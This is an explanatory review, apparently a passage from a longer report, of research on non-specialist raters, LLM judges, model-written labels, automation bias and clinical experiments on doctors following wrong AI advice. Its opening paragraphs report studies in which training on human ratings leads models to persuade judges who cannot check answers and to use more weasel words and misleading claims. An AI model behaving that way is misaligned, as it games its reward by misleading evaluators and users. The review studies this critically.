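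The flaw also makes the experiment more relevant to non-specialist raters in one respect. A reward model without the passage is in much the same position as an engineer without medical knowledge, since each has only the argument to go on. The most informative test would give the passage to the model in training but not to the reward model, to show whether a model that can find the right answer still learns to persuade when its judge can't check. Chandna and colleagues changed both models' access to the passage together, so their result doesn't settle that question.

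*Machine Bullshit* (2025) is consistent with Wen and colleagues' results, though it measures something different. It reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses earned the top rating of 5, an increase of 48%. On the Marketplace test set, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. Ratings can therefore improve while features that make answers hard to check become more common. This doesn't show that the model made more factual mistakes, since an unverified claim can still be correct.

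### Models that judge other models

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use one large language model to grade another's output, a method known as *LLM-as-a-judge*. The judge doesn't get tired and can apply knowledge from more fields than any one human rater has, but it may not judge specialist work as a specialist would.

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 prompts each for dietetics and clinical psychology and had GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 answer them. They asked ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists which answers in their field were better. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, and ten laypeople for each field later did too.

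| Who agreed on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Specialists with GPT-4, told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Specialists with GPT-4, without that instruction | 64% | 60% |
| Laypeople with GPT-4, without that instruction | 80% | 80% |

Two judges who picked at random would agree half the time, so 60% is not much. But the specialists agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and it would be unfair to expect a machine to agree with all of them. The gap to explain is therefore between 60–68% and about 73%, not 100%. The benefit of telling GPT-4 to act as an expert is also less certain than it looks, because with 25 prompts, a difference of four points is a single prompt.

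The reasons people gave are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist called a response "harmful, bad" because it gave the reader a probable diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. A dietitian objected to a misleading statement about carbohydrates. GPT-4 often overlooked such faults and justified its choice by repeating details from the answers. It also tended to treat longer, more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the specialists thought too much detail could confuse or worry a client.

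Szymanski and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 agreed with laypeople because its developers had trained it largely on laypeople's ratings. If so, non-specialists' preferences shape a model that then grades other models. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and a preference for detail learned from ordinary text could produce the same result.

Whatever its cause, this agreement can mislead anyone checking an automatic judge. A company that compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of its generalist raters would have found 80% agreement, higher than the agreement among the specialists, and might have concluded that the judge was excellent. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one may catch more of what the dietitians caught, but agreement with laypeople wouldn't show whether it did.

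### Models that write the labels

A model can also replace the person who writes labels, but two recent studies seem to contradict each other on how well this works. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that leading models fall short of experts in finance, law and biomedicine. *Aggregating Crowd of LLMs for Cost-Effective Data Annotation* (Liu and Hou, 2026) reports that groups of small, cheap models consistently beat individual human annotators, including on technical material.

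Tseng and colleagues took 200 items from each of five datasets that experts had labelled. They gave six models the guidelines written for human annotators and scored the models against the experts' labels.

| What the model had to label | Possible labels | Best accuracy of any single model |
|---|---|---|
| The relation between two names in a financial document | 22 | 73.0% |
| The direction of monetary policy that a sentence implies | 3 | 74.0% |
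| The type of a clause in a contract | 32 | 87.0% |
| The function of a passage in a legal decision | 7 | 47.5% |
| The role of a text segment in a Covid-19 abstract | 5 | 84.5% |

Tasks with fewer possible labels were not always easier. Models did best on contract clauses, with 32 possible labels, and worst on legal decisions, with seven. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering usually made it slightly less accurate. Models designed for long reasoning scored a little higher on most datasets, but the difference was rarely statistically significant.

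Tseng and colleagues also had three models discuss any item on which they disagreed, for up to two rounds. Agreement became almost perfect, but accuracy, though it improved, stayed well short of that. The models' agreement was therefore no better a guide to correctness than agreement among people. One model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely changed its first label even when another model gave the right one, and the researchers suggest that its reasoning may have led the others to adopt its wrong labels.

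Liu and Hou asked twelve small models to label each segment of a scientific abstract as background, purpose, method, finding or "other". The best model labelled 81.6% correctly, compared with 83.6% for GPT-4 and 46.4% for crowd workers. When Liu and Hou pooled the models' labels with the crowd's, simple majority voting reached 78.1%, less than the best small model alone. Methods that gave more weight to reliable annotators reached 84.0%.

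The fifth of Tseng and colleagues' datasets uses the same five labels for abstracts. The best model scored 84.5% on that task in one study and 83.6% in the other, though weaker models did much worse in both. Tseng and colleagues call the result a shortfall because they compare it with an expert answer key, while Liu and Hou call it a success because they compare it with individual crowd workers.

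Both comparisons favour one side. The experts who wrote the answer key score 100% against it by definition, but an expert labelling the same items alone would sometimes choose a different label from the agreed one. Tseng and colleagues did not measure how often this would happen, so they can't say how far the models are behind a working expert.

The 46.4% for crowd workers is unfair in the other direction. The data came from *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024), in which 415 workers labeled 3,177 segments. Combining their labels gave a best result of 81.5%, only about two points below GPT-4. Liu and Hou's figure is probably so much lower because it describes the workers' individual labels, while the 81.5% describes what a well-run project gets by combining them. An employer choosing between a group of models and a crowd should compare the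 models with the combined result.

The tasks matter as much as the comparison groups. A careful reader can often tell that a sentence describes a method without understanding the method, so labelling abstracts is close to the work that outsiders do well. Recognising what a passage contributes to a legal decision seems to require more knowledge of how judges write, and the models were wrong more than half the time on that task. Success on abstracts is therefore weak evidence that a model could label the legal passages or replace the cardiologist. Models have improved since both studies and would probably score higher today, but an employer would still need specialists' labels to measure the improvement.

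Liu and Hou's other dataset uses GPT-4's labels as its answer key. It contains 12,277 segments from 1,500 new papers in five fields, including mathematics and physics. A small model therefore loses a mark when it correctly labels a segment that GPT-4 got wrong, and gains one when it makes the same mistake as GPT-4. Liu and Hou acknowledge that GPT-4's labels are imperfect and may bias the results. They had a practical reason for using them, since paying experts for 12,277 labels would have defeated the purpose of a method that they estimate costs about 3% as much as GPT-4.

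When He et al. combined GPT-4's labels with the crowd's, two of the eight methods for combining them reached 87.5% and 87.0% accuracy, higher than either source alone. This worked because the crowd and GPT-4 had different strengths, so labels from one could correct some of the other's mistakes. In Szymanski et al.'s study, however, laypeople agreed with GPT-4 on four out of five answers, including some that specialists would have judged differently. Pooling the laypeople's verdicts with GPT-4's would do little to correct the mistakes they shared.

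## Why people accept a wrong answer from an AI

A mistake that a chatbot learned in training does harm only if somebody acts on it. A patient who reads a wrong dose of lisinopril could check it against the leaflet in the packet, and an engineer with a wrong formula could test it on a simple example. In the 1990s, psychologists began to study why people skip such checks, starting with pilots.

### From cockpits to chatbots

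Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias as relying on a computer's output instead of searching carefully for information. Aviation Today (2000) reports an experiment they ran with Mark Burdick of NASA. Eighty students flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The students with the aid had a much lower response rate than those who had only their instruments.

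*Automation* compares how people handled the same events with and without the aid. The aid caused at least the omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system hasn't flagged it. People with the aid did slightly better on all the other events.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found such errors among professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. When explaining their decisions afterwards, pilots also tended to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. An employer therefore may not be able to rely on what staff say about whether they checked.

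*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on automation bias and *complacency*, which means monitoring a machine less closely than one should. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately, but the review explains both in terms of attention. Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A doctor who reads an AI summary between two patients is in a similar position.

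But a pilot with a faulty aid still has other instruments that show the correct reading, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a drug may have only its answer. If he accepts a wrong dose, he hasn't discounted any contrary evidence, because he had none. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) covers his case by defining automation bias as relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. By that definition, believing a chatbot that is nearly always right is not necessarily a bias, even when the answer is wrong.

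### Why people don't check

People usually see a chatbot's answer before they have formed their own. They then start from that answer and adjust too little, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed user studies of AI systems, many of which explain their output. They report that people rely more on advice they see before forming a view, and that people who form a view first tend to use the advice more appropriately and decide more accurately.

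Checking also takes effort, and the better the system is, the less often the effort pays off. On average,

answers checked per mistake caught = 1 / (share of answers that are wrong × share of mistakes the checker notices)

Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and that a non-specialist notices a quarter of the mistakes. He has to check an average of 200 answers to catch one mistake, which takes ten hours at three minutes each. A specialist who notices nine mistakes in ten needs less than three hours. If the chatbot improves until only 0.5% of its answers are wrong, the non-specialist needs 40 hours. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone who stops checking isn't necessarily lazy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that fits this account. People made more errors from relying too much on an aid when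 it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

A reader who doubts an answer must still decide whether to trust the system or himself. Horowitz and Kahn studied this choice in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents judged whether aeroplanes in pictures belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had only seconds to answer and could not see every feature clearly. After most answers they received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. People who had done well in practice switched less often, although the difference was small.

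People may also think that checking an answer is someone else's job. A rater may assume that the company has tested its chatbot, while the company relies on the rater. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss problems that the automation had not flagged and to follow automated directives that other information contradicted. Each member may have left the checking to the other, or both may have trusted the same display. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow such directives but did not reduce missed problems, probably because a message on the screen gives a suspicious person something to question.

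Complacency may be too simple an explanation for why people accept wrong answers. Alberdi (2009) argues that such errors often come from complex reasoning under uncertainty, and that how people use a computer's help depends on the case, their skill and the system's design. The same person may therefore check one answer thoroughly and accept another after only a glance.

### Measuring the effect of wrong advice

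The most direct measure of automation bias is the share of initially correct judgements that wrong advice overturns:

overturn rate = people who switch from right to wrong / people who were right at first and then received wrong advice

A rate of 20% means one in five people who had the right answer gave it up. The equivalent measure for algorithm aversion is the share of people with a wrong first answer who kept it after receiving correct advice. Both measures leave out people who agreed with the advice from the start, because nobody can tell whether they would have followed it.

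Some experiments show people the advice without first asking for their own answer, so they need a comparison group that gets no advice. Suppose 80 of 100 nurses judge a dose correctly without advice, but only 50 of another 100 do so after seeing wrong advice. About 20 of the second group would have been wrong anyway, so the advice accounts for only about 30 of their 50 errors.

Experiments that ask for a first answer also need cases without advice, because some people change their minds when they look again. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents received no advice in about one round in nine, but they could not revise their answers in those rounds, so the survey can't show how many switches would have happened without advice. Asking for a first answer may also make people less suggestible, and few chatbot users write down their own answer before they read the chatbot's.

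The comparison with no advice also shows whether an aid does more good than harm. Let 95 of 100 nurses be right when they see right advice. If the aid is right with probability a, their overall accuracy, in per cent, is

95a + 50(1 − a)

The aid raises the nurses' accuracy above their unaided 80% only if it is right more than two thirds of the time. An aid that is right 90% of the time would raise their accuracy to 90.5%, even though it causes 30 extra errors in every 100 cases where it is wrong. That is only half a percentage point more than the 90% the clinic could get by accepting every suggestion.

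### What makes an answer look authoritative

Horowitz and Kahn's survey is a good test of the source label because each piece of advice was a single identification, "friendly" or "enemy", and only the description of the adviser changed. The adviser was described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst that had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was "still undergoing testing". People switched their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they got advice. The claim of extensive testing raised switching by less than two percentage points for both AI and human advisers. In this survey, the claim did not indicate whether the advice was right, although it is sensible to listen more to a tested adviser.

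Labelling the adviser as AI had no consistent effect. People switched their answers more often on a human's advice than on an algorithm's when the adviser was well tested, but the reverse was true when the adviser was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect a half-trained human to make more mistakes than a half-trained machine.

Fluency is hard to isolate because rewording an answer usually changes what it claims. This happened when Hosking and colleagues had models write more assertively.

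The evidence on length is better. In an experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 people estimated the chance that a model's answer was right, and they gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer. The paper used answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Explanations came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, these were typically about 115 words, about 34 words, or just the answer with a phrase such as "I am sure".

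Long explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by the chance that a person rated a random right answer above a random wrong one, which is 0.5 for someone guessing. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference.

Some of the extra words added technical detail. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5's long explanation discussed velocity, kinetic energy and momentum. A physicist could have used those details to check the answer. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so the details gave them more claims to believe without helping them judge those claims. The experiment doesn't show how longer explanations would affect specialists.

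Participants also overestimated how accurate the models were on multiple-choice questions, but the choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers chose questions to get an even spread of easy and hard ones for each model, and on those questions GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time and PaLM 2 only 50%. Someone who expected the models to do as well as usual would have overestimated their accuracy. The choice of questions doesn't undermine the result about length, because the same questions appeared with explanations of every length.

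Stated confidence also had a strong effect. Estimates rose when "I am not sure" became "I am somewhat sure", and again when it became "I am sure". This is reasonable if the wording reflects how likely the answer is to be right, and it could. The models' internal probabilities for their answers separated right from wrong with a score of about 0.75 to 0.78, whereas people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. So the explanations left out useful information about how reliable the answers were.

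When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the model's wording matched its internal confidence, participants judged its reliability better. But the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they could tell that an answer was doubtful without knowing a better one.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports that an explanation can also increase confidence in a wrong verdict. People who judged without help had low confidence, whether they were right or wrong. With retrieved evidence or a model's explanation, their confidence averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when they were wrong. The help had removed a doubt that might have made them look further. People were more confident with retrieved evidence than with explanations. Ziadeh and Knoche also describe explanations that raised users' confidence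 in one system but made them doubt their conclusions in another.

### Cadets and experts who resisted

Kahn and colleagues gave the aeroplane test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier international survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could check the plane against a guide.

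| | Young public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Planes identified correctly in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Estimated rate when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The 9.0% and 3.9% understate how often wrong advice misled both groups, because the totals appear to include rounds in which the advice was right and nobody could be misled. Kahn and colleagues' statistical model uses only rounds with wrong advice, which roughly doubles both figures. The doubled figures are still lower than the overturn rate because they include people who had misidentified the plane before receiving advice.

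Kahn and colleagues' counts don't support their further conclusion that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. The advice was randomly right or wrong, so it should have been right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds. If the cadets rejected it in 229 of those, they turned down nearly nine correct suggestions in ten. But they had identified 77% of the planes correctly in practice, so in most of these rounds they had probably given the right answer already. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer, but counting people who already agreed with the advice as rejecting it would be a bigger problem.

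The difference between the groups is more credible because it remained after the researchers allowed for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and background in AI, none of which had a significant effect. The researchers attribute the difference to the cadets' military training, which is plausible but untested. The cadets were volunteers from a compulsory course, and they took the test three years after the public did. Chatbots became common in those years, although Kahn and colleagues doubt that this changed much.

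The cadets paid attention to the adviser's record, switching in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. The young members of the public showed no clear response to either label, but a sample of 702 could easily miss an effect as small as the one in the full survey.

Ziadeh and Knoche's review also gives reason to doubt that automation bias is universal. They count nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of those that found it had used crowd workers on tasks in which the workers had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found none had tested experts on tasks resembling their real work. Three studies of experts on realistic tasks did find some bias, but much less of it. (The breakdown adds up to ten positive studies, not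 nine, so the counts are approximate.)

Ziadeh and Knoche think that crowd workers had no reason to try hard. That may be part of it, but in Beck and colleagues' study, a bonus had no clear effect on crowd workers who checked emissions tables. The experts in these studies also knew more and were doing a familiar task, so the review can't separate the effects of motivation and knowledge.

Of the studies that found automation bias, two come closest to testing competent non-specialists, because their participants had domain training but were doing work they did not normally do. In one, medical students labelled articles by topic. These results suggest that general knowledge of a field gives less protection than practice at the task, but two studies are too few to establish this.

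Better evidence of algorithm aversion comes from experiments that change only what people believe about the source. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents were less willing to switch their answers on the advice of a well-tested algorithm than on the advice of a human described the same way. The physicians in Shekar and colleagues' follow-up rated AI replies lower than doctors' replies only when they knew which were which. Horowitz and Kahn also cite research in which people trusted a normally reliable system less after it failed once.

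### When people trust too much or too little

A person's knowledge of the task matters most, because without it he can do little except accept or reject the answer. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. Deferring therefore served these participants better than trusting their own judgement, even though it meant accepting many wrong answers. Those who thought they knew more about a topic were no better at estimating whether the model was right, so a company couldn't have identified the better judges by asking people how much they knew.

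Experience with AI has a less certain effect. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience in an index of AI background. People at the bottom of the index switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, those in the middle about 25%, and those at the top about 16%. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, suggesting that people who know a little about AI trust it too much. But they counted switches after both right and wrong advice, so the middle group may have corrected more errors as well as made more. Few people were near the top of the index, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. In the later comparison with the cadets, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice.

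People lean on advice more when a task is hard. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people switched their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often when the advice came from an AI and 4 points more often when it came from a human. This can be reasonable, since some of the harder pictures hid a feature they needed. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people look to an AI most in middling cases, where the data conflict, and may ignore it when a case seems obvious. But a case can also seem obvious to someone who knows too little to see the difficulty, as the dose of lisinopril did to the engineer.

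The effect of stakes is the hardest to study, because an experiment can't put lives at risk. Horowitz and Kahn note earlier research suggesting that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, but no lives depended on the answers in their own survey. Military accidents show that people can accept a system's wrong output or disregard its correct output even when lives are at risk. In 2003, failures in the tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian. The crew were under extreme stress, so the case can't show how they would have treated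 the same advice with time to check it.

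## What clinical experiments show about specialists and non-specialists

Doctors from different specialties often read the same images, so researchers can give them identical advice and compare how they respond. Emergency physicians, for example, often review chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists do. They are competent non-specialists at this task, though they have more relevant practice than an engineer judging a dose of lisinopril.

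Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short patient history, a list of findings and a proposed diagnosis. Some doctors were told that this advice came from an AI model called CHEST-AI, and others that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both sources were described as having a record on a par with experts in the field. Human experts had actually prepared all the advice. Each doctor received six correct diagnoses and two wrong ones.

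Radiologists scored about 40 percentage points lower when the advice was wrong than when it was right, and the other physicians about 38 points lower. This makes it look as if specialist training gave no protection, but the similarity comes from how the researchers scored the answers. A doctor was right if he accepted a correct diagnosis or rejected a wrong one. The published results can be turned into rates of acceptance, which differ much more between the groups:

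| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | about 90% | about 75% |
| Accepted wrong advice | about 50% | about 62% |
| Accepted both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 42% |
| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 17% |

Radiologists accepted wrong advice about 41 percentage points less often than correct advice. For the other physicians the difference was only 13 points, so they were much worse at telling good advice from bad. They also rejected about a quarter of the correct diagnoses, so a general warning to be more sceptical would not have solved their problem.

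Even the radiologists accepted half of the wrong diagnoses, and the scoring was lenient, because a doctor who rejected a wrong diagnosis got credit even if his alternative was also wrong. But no one read the X-rays without advice, and some were meant to be hard, so we can't tell how many of these mistakes the doctors would have made alone. Wrong advice was especially harmful in two cases that tested known blind spots, behind the heart and at the tops of the lungs. A doctor who knows that people miss things in these places will check them again regardless of the advice.

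Radiologists rated the quality of the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as coming from an AI. The other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly. The label did not significantly change how often either group's final diagnosis was right. A hospital that surveyed its radiologists might therefore conclude that they distrust AI, and wrongly expect that distrust to protect them from its mistakes.

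### What non-specialists gain and lose

Two years later, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which all the advice was correct (*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, 2023). Some X-rays carried a mark showing where the problem was. The mark raised the average accuracy of internal and emergency physicians by 5.7% and that of radiologists by 3.4%. With the mark, the non-radiologists did about as well as the radiologists.

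This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that non-specialists benefit more from such marks. The first gain just reached statistical significance and the second did not, but the study's main analysis did not test whether the two gains differed. The experiment also can't show what a mark in the wrong place would do, and a doctor who doesn't know where to look may welcome a wrong mark as readily as a right one.

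The radiologists' dislike of AI advice had disappeared by then. They rated it about the same as human advice and were slightly more confident in their diagnoses when they thought an AI had helped. The earlier result may therefore be weak evidence of how radiologists as a profession regard AI.

General practitioners who judge skin lesions are also working outside their specialty. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study, 50 of them gave a diagnosis, saw the output of a fictitious AI, and could then change their minds. On everyday cases, correct output raised the share of correct diagnoses from 73.6% to 86.8%. On a different set of cases, wrong output lowered the share of correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points and the share of correct choices of treatment or follow-up by 29. The doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points even when the output was wrong.

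Because these doctors first answered without help, the study shows how much good advice helped them and how much bad advice hurt them. Bad advice had the larger effect, but if both figures applied to the same cases, an AI would have to be wrong more than about 35% of the time to make these doctors worse on average.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger simulated study of 223 health professionals, which Kücking and colleagues published in 2026 as *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*. Correct AI support raised the professionals' chance of a correct decision "by a factor of ten", while wrong recommendations made them significantly less accurate than they were without help. The factor of ten presumably refers to odds, since someone who is already right more than 10% of the time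 can't become ten times as likely to be right. If a nurse would be right 60% of the time alone, multiplying her odds by ten would raise that to about 94%.

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) reports that non-specialists in an earlier study by Kücking's group were especially likely to agree with incorrect AI recommendations. Another experiment suggests that relevant training matters more than years at work. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, health professionals judged whether photographs of chronic wounds showed maceration (skin damage from moisture). People with a relevant formal qualification were significantly more accurate than those without one, but length of work experience made no significant difference. An AI model was right 90% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the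 professionals as a whole. That gap was not statistically significant, but the model was clearly more accurate than the people who lacked the qualification. Those people would have done better on average by accepting its answers, even though they were the least able to notice when it was wrong.

### Experience within one specialty

Most other experiments compare beginners with veterans of the same specialty. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, which expresses how suspicious a breast image looks and guides what happens next. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*,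 a review of AI in diagnosis, gives the results:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, the groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that tested its readers only on those cases would see no reason to prefer the experienced ones. More experienced readers did better when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced were right less than half the time.

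All 27 readers were radiologists, so these figures show the effect of experience within a field, not the effect of being a non-specialist. They also don't show how much the wrong suggestions worsened the readers' performance. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged they had not compared these results with readings done without AI.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) does include that comparison. Nine readers checked brain scans from 20 patients for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 of 30 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. With so few readers, one very experienced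 reader who was unusually reluctant to accept the AI's marks could have made a large difference, but the pattern is what one would expect if experience helps people dismiss a false alarm.

Radiology trainees showed an even sharper contrast. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 residents 15 invented breast cases, written by ChatGPT and checked by two radiologists. Each case included an AI estimate of cancer risk, and about half of these estimates were deliberately wrong. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. When the patient had cancer, they made 23 correct choices out of 25 with a right estimate and 12 with a wrong one. Residents in their fourth or fifth year hardly changed, at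 90.7% and 89.3%.

The senior residents had all completed a dedicated rotation in breast imaging, so the study can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of extra years in radiology. They also resisted wrong advice almost completely, which is surprising because the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study did not. One likely reason is that the residents read written reports, not images. The report described the lump, and a trained reader could see that the risk estimate didn't fit the description. Someone looking at a mammogram must first decide what is there, and a wrong suggestion can influence that decision too. The residents also saw wrong advice so often that they easily came to distrust it. When asked how confident they were in the wrong estimates, the senior residents typically gave the lowest of five ratings, while the junior residents gave the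 middle one.

### How much weight to give the machine

Advice can influence a doctor's answer without replacing it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each round, half of the images had a time limit.

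The AI improved the experts' performance overall. But experts who had been right on their own changed to a wrong answer after inaccurate advice at a rate of about 7%. Earlier research in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. These figures are far below the 50% of wrong diagnoses that Gaube and colleagues' radiologists accepted, partly because the lower figures leave out doctors who would have been wrong anyway.

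Researchers often measure the pull of numerical advice with a *weight of advice*:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first says 40%, the AI says 60% and she settles on 50%, she has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. They treat this as evidence of anchoring.

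That conclusion is open to doubt. Rosbach and colleagues themselves note that giving honest, independent advice a weight of one half is generally reasonable, because averaging two estimates cancels some of their error. The experts' performance also improved, which is hard to explain if the AI's influence was simply a bias. The effect of time pressure is more worrying, because it made the experts rely more on the AI. They did not abandon correct answers more often, but when they did abandon one, their new answer was further from the truth.

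More experienced experts, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. This agrees with the mammography and aneurysm results, but relying less helps only when the AI is wrong.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) shows this with an AI that was usually right. Doctors diagnosed ear conditions from images, saw the AI's diagnosis and could then revise their own. In 499 of 1,300 assessments, their first answer differed from the AI's. Professors accepted the AI's answer in 66% of these cases, senior residents in 84% and junior residents in 80%. When doctors of any rank accepted it, they were right 96% of the time.

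The professors were the most independent, but they reached the correct diagnosis in only 11 of the 26 cases where they overruled the AI. Junior residents did so in 8 of 48. Across all the assessments, doctors corrected 384 wrong answers after seeing the AI's answer and changed 46 correct ones to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI's answer matched the doctor's correct first answer, so it is very unlikely to have caused the change.

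A high rate of acceptance is therefore not enough to show that doctors have automation bias. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found that laypeople diagnosing imaginary patients switched their answer in only 45.7% of trials when an AI voice disagreed with them. This doesn't show that they are better judges than ear specialists, because the experiment had no correct answers and so couldn't test whether they should have switched.

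### Advice from a chatbot

A chatbot can give a whole argument for its diagnosis, rather than just a suggested category or a mark on a scan. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested what happens when that argument is wrong. The 44 doctors in their randomised trial had all taken a 20-hour course in using AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult or ignore a model's suggestions (the model was ChatGPT-4o, according to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*). One group saw the suggestions unaltered, and the other saw suggestions in which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases.

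The doctors who received the errors reasoned less accurately. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that they scored 14 percentage points below the other group's 84.9% and were 18.3 points less accurate in choosing the most likely diagnosis. If the 14 points are an average over all six cases, and the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the gap in those three was about 28 points.

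AI-Rx presents this as the harm caused by using AI, but the comparison group had AI too, so the trial measures the harm done by wrong suggestions compared with ordinary ones. Sánchez points out that the trial also doesn't show that the course was useless, because it had no group of untrained doctors. They might have done even worse.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who used GPT-4 alongside their usual resources with doctors who used only the usual resources. Sánchez reports that, among the 50 doctors, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The study was small, and its results are compatible with a benefit of up to eight points.

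The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked poor questions. The trial did not test which. Sánchez hypothesizes that a doctor can check a mark on an image by looking at the marked spot, but that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If so, doctors can't easily tell when the chatbot's answer is better than their own, and will sometimes reject good advice and accept bad. This could explain the results of both trials.

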